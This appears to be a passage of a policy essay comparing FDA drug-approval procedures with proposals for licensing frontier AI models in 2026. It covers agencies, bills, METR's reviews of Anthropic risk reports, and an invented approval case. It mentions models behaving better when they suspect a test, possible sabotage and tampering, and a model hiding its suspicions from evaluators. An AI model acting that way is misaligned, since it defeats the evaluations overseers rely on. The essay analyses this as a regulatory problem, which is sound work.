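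Both accounts can be true. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Like Novavax in 2025, it had received no formal refusal that it could appeal.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without rules. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants any such restriction to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

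| Body | Power over a frontier model | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Demands information, evaluates models, fines developers | Yes, by telling a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| EU scientific panel | Sends formal alerts about risks | No |
| US Commerce Department | Controls exports | In practice, as in June 2026 |
| CAISI | Tests models by agreement | No |
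| NSA director | Decides which models the voluntary scheme covers | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | No |
| California and New York | Can penalize developers that break disclosure and reporting rules | Neither state requires approval |

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws give outsiders more to examine, but the developer still decides whether to release a model.

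The companies have also made voluntary promises. Six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor hired by the developer may see more than a government reviewer does, but cannot refuse a license.

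### What Congress might change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the FDA's system, because developers would need approval before releasing a model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organizations to check models, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do its own testing.

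Another bill, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of these proposals is law.

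A power to block a model is useful when the evaluators miss a danger that the secretary sees. We can learn more from the FDA's history about the opposite case, in which the evaluators want to stop a product and the secretary wants it on the market. A bill needs a rule for that case if it makes a cabinet secretary the decision-maker or leaves the testing to outside organizations.

The voluntary scheme has a related weakness. Under the June order, the NSA director both defines a covered model and judges whether a given model meets that definition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centers would add expertise, but the agencies could ignore them,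 just as the FDA can ignore its advisory committees.

### The debate about an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered approval regulation for frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined it as a system in which the government licenses a product partly on the basis of experiments the developer has to run. They thought a simple version would fit frontier AI poorly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since developers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and several companies may share in building and deploying it. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms, and those harms can spread well beyond the model's users. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule approval out, and thought that better testing and experience with lighter rules could remove some of the obstacles.

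In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry, treats the agency as a source of lessons, not a model to copy. One lesson, in the section *Lessons from the FDA Model*, is that regulators should judge both whether a product is safe and whether it works. AI policy has focused on risk and paid too little attention to whether systems do what their developers promise.

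FDA reviewers assess a drug's benefits as well as its harms, so a director who overrules them is at least disputing their estimate of the benefits. If AI reviewers assess only danger, a minister could overrule them by claiming benefits to economic growth or national security that no one has checked.

*Safe before sale*, a 2023 paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew principles for overseeing the most capable AI models from the FDA's regulation of medical products. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued that approval regulation deserves serious consideration, but set out several steps governments should take before applying it to frontier models.

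OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to the idea. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment and evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The request doesn't settle who should make the final decision, because a company can support evaluation before deployment without supporting a regulator's right to refuse deployment.

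Opponents of licensing fear delay and foreign competition. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, said in July that the administration would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, objected even to the government's informal control over who gets new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Others favor an arrangement like FINRA, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that industry and the administration might soon agree on one.

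Sacks has a point about cost, and the FDA's record shows that delay can harm people, just as a bad approval can. But events in the summer of 2026 weaken the case for doing without a formal process. The government had disclaimed any power to license models, yet it kept two companies' models from most customers for a time. A formal refusal at the FDA comes with a statutory test, notice and a chance to go to court, but a developer whose model is blocked outside a licensing system may get none of these.

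### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug reviewers broadly agree on what a good trial looks like, even though they often disagree about whether a particular trial is good enough. A director who approves a drug on weaker evidence has to explain how it meets the legal standard. AI has no equivalent agreement or legal standard, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

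Randomized trials can answer some questions about AI. For instance, researchers can give a model to half of a group of novices and see whether it helps them carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. They can't run such a trial for a rare act of sabotage or an attack by a hostile government. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

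It is also unclear how much experts agree about AI safety. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using experts' judgments as the answer key. They estimated that a human would match the key 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If three experts each matched it 77 percent of the time and judged independently, all three would agree less than half the time. Choosing between research ideas is a different task from judging a safety case, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that panels would often split and that whoever picks the panel would have considerable influence.

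Disagreements over real risk reports support the same conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear but questioned the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment testing was. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had considered the danger of AI fully automating AI research, but not the danger of AI greatly speeding up that research before then.

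That second objection came up again in November. Anthropic had published another report in August, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed how much it revealed, assuming the company had not left out the worst. METR then studied internal data and judged that the August report had understated how much progress was accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers go faster.

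The redactions may have been justified, but they leave outsiders choosing between two parties' conclusions. The FDA also depends on developers, because drug companies run their own trials, but it can demand the underlying patient data and inspect trial sites, whereas METR sees what Anthropic agrees to show it. If a regulator relied on voluntary access, its leaders could dismiss reviewers' objections as uninformed, and they would sometimes be right.

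Speed is another problem. A drug's chemistry stays the same throughout the FDA's review, but AI developers can release new models within months. Anthropic gave selected partners its first Mythos model in April 2026 and had launched Mythos 5 by June. FDA appeals can last 90 days, and an AI developer might replace the disputed model before an appeal that long ended. Writing new rules also takes time, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

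Whether a regulator can undo a mistaken approval depends on how the developer releases the model. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so in June it was able to cut off every user within a day. That makes a mistake easier to reverse than it is for the FDA, since a drug company can't recall pills that patients have already taken. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and no later order will retrieve the copies. One set of rules is therefore unlikely to suit both kinds of release.

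A model can also do harm before its release, while the developer's own staff are using it. Drug law covers the corresponding stage by requiring a company to notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people and generally wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. The voluntary American scheme for AI also allows up to 30 days, but the order gives the government no power to impose a hold when that period ends.

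### An invented case under the FDA's rules

Suppose a country has given its AI regulator the FDA's powers and procedures. A company wants to release a model that repairs other companies' software without supervision, and its safety case claims that the model will not tamper with the systems it works on. The main evidence is 3,000 simulated jobs in which the model could have tampered but never did. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent.

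Two reviewers read the model's written reasoning and find that it mentioned a possible test in 2,400 of the jobs. Good behavior in those jobs may reveal little about how the model behaves when it thinks the work is real. Excluding them leaves 600 jobs and raises the upper limit on the rate of tampering to about 0.5 percent. If customers gave the model a million jobs a day, that limit would correspond to about 5,000 acts of tampering daily, up from 1,000. The model may also have suspected a test in some of the 600 jobs without writing it down, in which case even 0.5 percent is too low.

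The reviewers recommend refusal, and the office director who would normally sign the decision agrees with them. The company replies that nobody has ever seen the model tamper with anything. An outside panel splits 5 to 5. The agency head finds the company's argument good enough. Then a minister who wants the economic benefits asks for the model's release by the end of the month.

Under the FDA's rules, the model would probably reach the market on time. The panel only advises, and the agency head can take the decision away from the office director and sign it. The reviewers' objection would stay in the file, but they could not appeal, because the FDA's internal review does not cover the commissioner's decisions.

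If the head of a center had signed instead, the reviewers could have appealed, but only on procedural grounds, and the release could have gone ahead during the appeal. At a million jobs a day, customers could have given the model 90 million jobs by the end of a 90-day appeal.

The minister would not have to put anything in writing. If the agency head had hesitated, the minister could have tried to order the release, or the President could have replaced the agency head. American courts have questioned a minister's power to give such an order but have not ruled it out. The company would be satisfied, so only outsiders would have a reason to sue. Everyone who made the decision might have acted lawfully, yet only the agency head, who wanted the release, would have ruled on the reviewers' point about test recognition.

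The five changes below apply to this case one at a time. Each is based on a single FDA decision, which can show how a rule fails but not that its replacement would work.

### Making the decision-maker sign

The regulator could require the most senior person who insists on a release to sign for it. In the invented case, that would be the agency head, or the minister if the head had doubts and the minister insisted.

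The precedent is the health secretary's signed order on Plan B One-Step, which a judge could test by the reasons it gave. This suggests that a minister who has to sign will think harder about the reviewers' objection, but that isn't certain, since the health secretary was willing to sign a weak explanation.

The model would probably still be released, so this change improves accountability more than safety. However, a minister with a formal role in product decisions may intervene more often, and companies will lobby the minister accordingly. The rule would also have to cover instructions to delay a release, because otherwise a minister could stop a model with a phone call.

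A stricter version would give the final decision to a career scientist whom the minister could not overrule. That would have kept the model off the market. But elected leaders could not correct a scientist who was too cautious, and in the United States the *Slaughter* ruling would make such a law vulnerable to challenge in court.

### Requiring reasons, with a consequence for silence

The agency head could also be required to explain the decision in writing and answer the reviewers' main objection. A general statement that the totality of the evidence was reassuring would not be enough. The head would have to explain why the 2,400 jobs in which the model suspected it was being tested still count, or why 600 are enough. If the minister's economic argument influenced the decision, the estimate of the economic benefits would also go into the file, where the reviewers could check it.

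Nobody enforced a similar duty in the Tzield case, which suggests that this one needs a consequence for breaking it. If the head files no adequate answer by the deadline, the office director's refusal would stand. Regulators should choose this default carefully, because the opposite one could be fairer to a company that has waited months for a decision.

Security would limit how much of the head's explanation the public could read, because an honest one might reveal how to evade the regulator's tests or what the model can do in an attack. The regulator could publish a summary and give the full version to a court or a legislative committee with clearance, though a sealed record is much less useful to independent scientists. A long, well-written explanation could also still be wrong about the tests.

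### Letting the appeal reach the merits

The board that heard the eteplirsen appeal could formally review only whether the agency had followed proper procedure. A similar appeal in the hypothetical case would fail, because the agency head had listened to the reviewers and read everything.

An appeal on the merits would let independent experts decide whether the safety case met the standard. Their decision would be hard to predict, because the outside panel has already split, and if experts on AI safety disagree as often as *TASTE* suggests, a different set of three appeal judges might reach the opposite decision. Asking the judges a broad question such as "Is the model safe?" would mostly give them the agency head's discretion. They might answer a narrower question more consistently, such as whether the test results would look any different if the model were behaving well only because it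 suspected a test.

An AI regulator should probably not copy the FDA's ban on new evidence in appeals. The ban makes some sense when new evidence means another clinical trial, but an AI lab may be able to rerun a simulation in days. The appeal panel could therefore order a run with new jobs that look more like real work, and settle part of the dispute with data.

The drawback is that the final decision moves to people whom voters cannot remove and may never have heard of. The losing side would also have a reason to appeal every close case. The regulator would need enough experts without ties to the developer, but many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

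### Pausing the release during an appeal

None of these rights helps much if the model is already running. When reviewers appeal, the regulator could pause the release for a fixed time, perhaps 14 days. In the invented case, the pause would prevent the model from handling up to 14 million jobs while the panel ran its new tests.

Regulators could set such a pause the way the FDA set its two-month safety rule for the first COVID-19 vaccines, when the agency chose the period in advance and kept to it under pressure. The comparison is loose, because the vaccine rule was a data requirement and not part of an appeal, but it suggests that leaders will find a waiting period harder to shorten if the regulator publishes it before any company is waiting.

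Even a short pause can do harm. The model might find security flaws that defenders need to fix at once, and the June restrictions on Mythos 5 kept it from defenders in allied countries as well as from possible attackers. A rival abroad might also release a similar model in the meantime. Reviewers could use appeals to obstruct a model they disliked. To prevent this, the regulator might require two reviewers to agree on the grounds for an appeal, or let an independent scientist dismiss a weak one within a day.

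A regulator might reasonably accept a shorter pause for a model that the developer hosts, because the regulator can order a shutdown later. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the pause is the last chance to correct a mistake.

### Putting conditions on a provisional release

The agency head and the reviewers might both accept a limited release. The developer would host the model, offer it to 50 customers, log its work and give an outside tester access. Within 60 days, the tester would have to produce 3,000 clean jobs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. That would bring the upper limit back to about 0.1 percent, provided the model wasn't hiding its suspicions.

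Accelerated approval works on a similar principle, but it can go wrong, as it did with aducanumab when Biogen ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result. An AI regulator could infer that permission should lapse automatically if the developer does not provide the evidence. The developer would then have to reapply, and the agency could stop the model without proving it unsafe.

Parts of this already exist. When the European Commission investigates a systemic risk, the AI Act lets it make a developer's own commitments binding. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was in practice a provisional release, although the government did not publish what the company had to show before everyone could use the model.

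An automatic deadline is hard to enforce. By day 60, the 50 customers may have built products on the model and will ask their representatives for an extension, and the minister who wanted the release will support them. The regulator also needs staff who can read the logs. No condition helps if the worst harm comes in the first week, or if someone steals the weights during the trial period.
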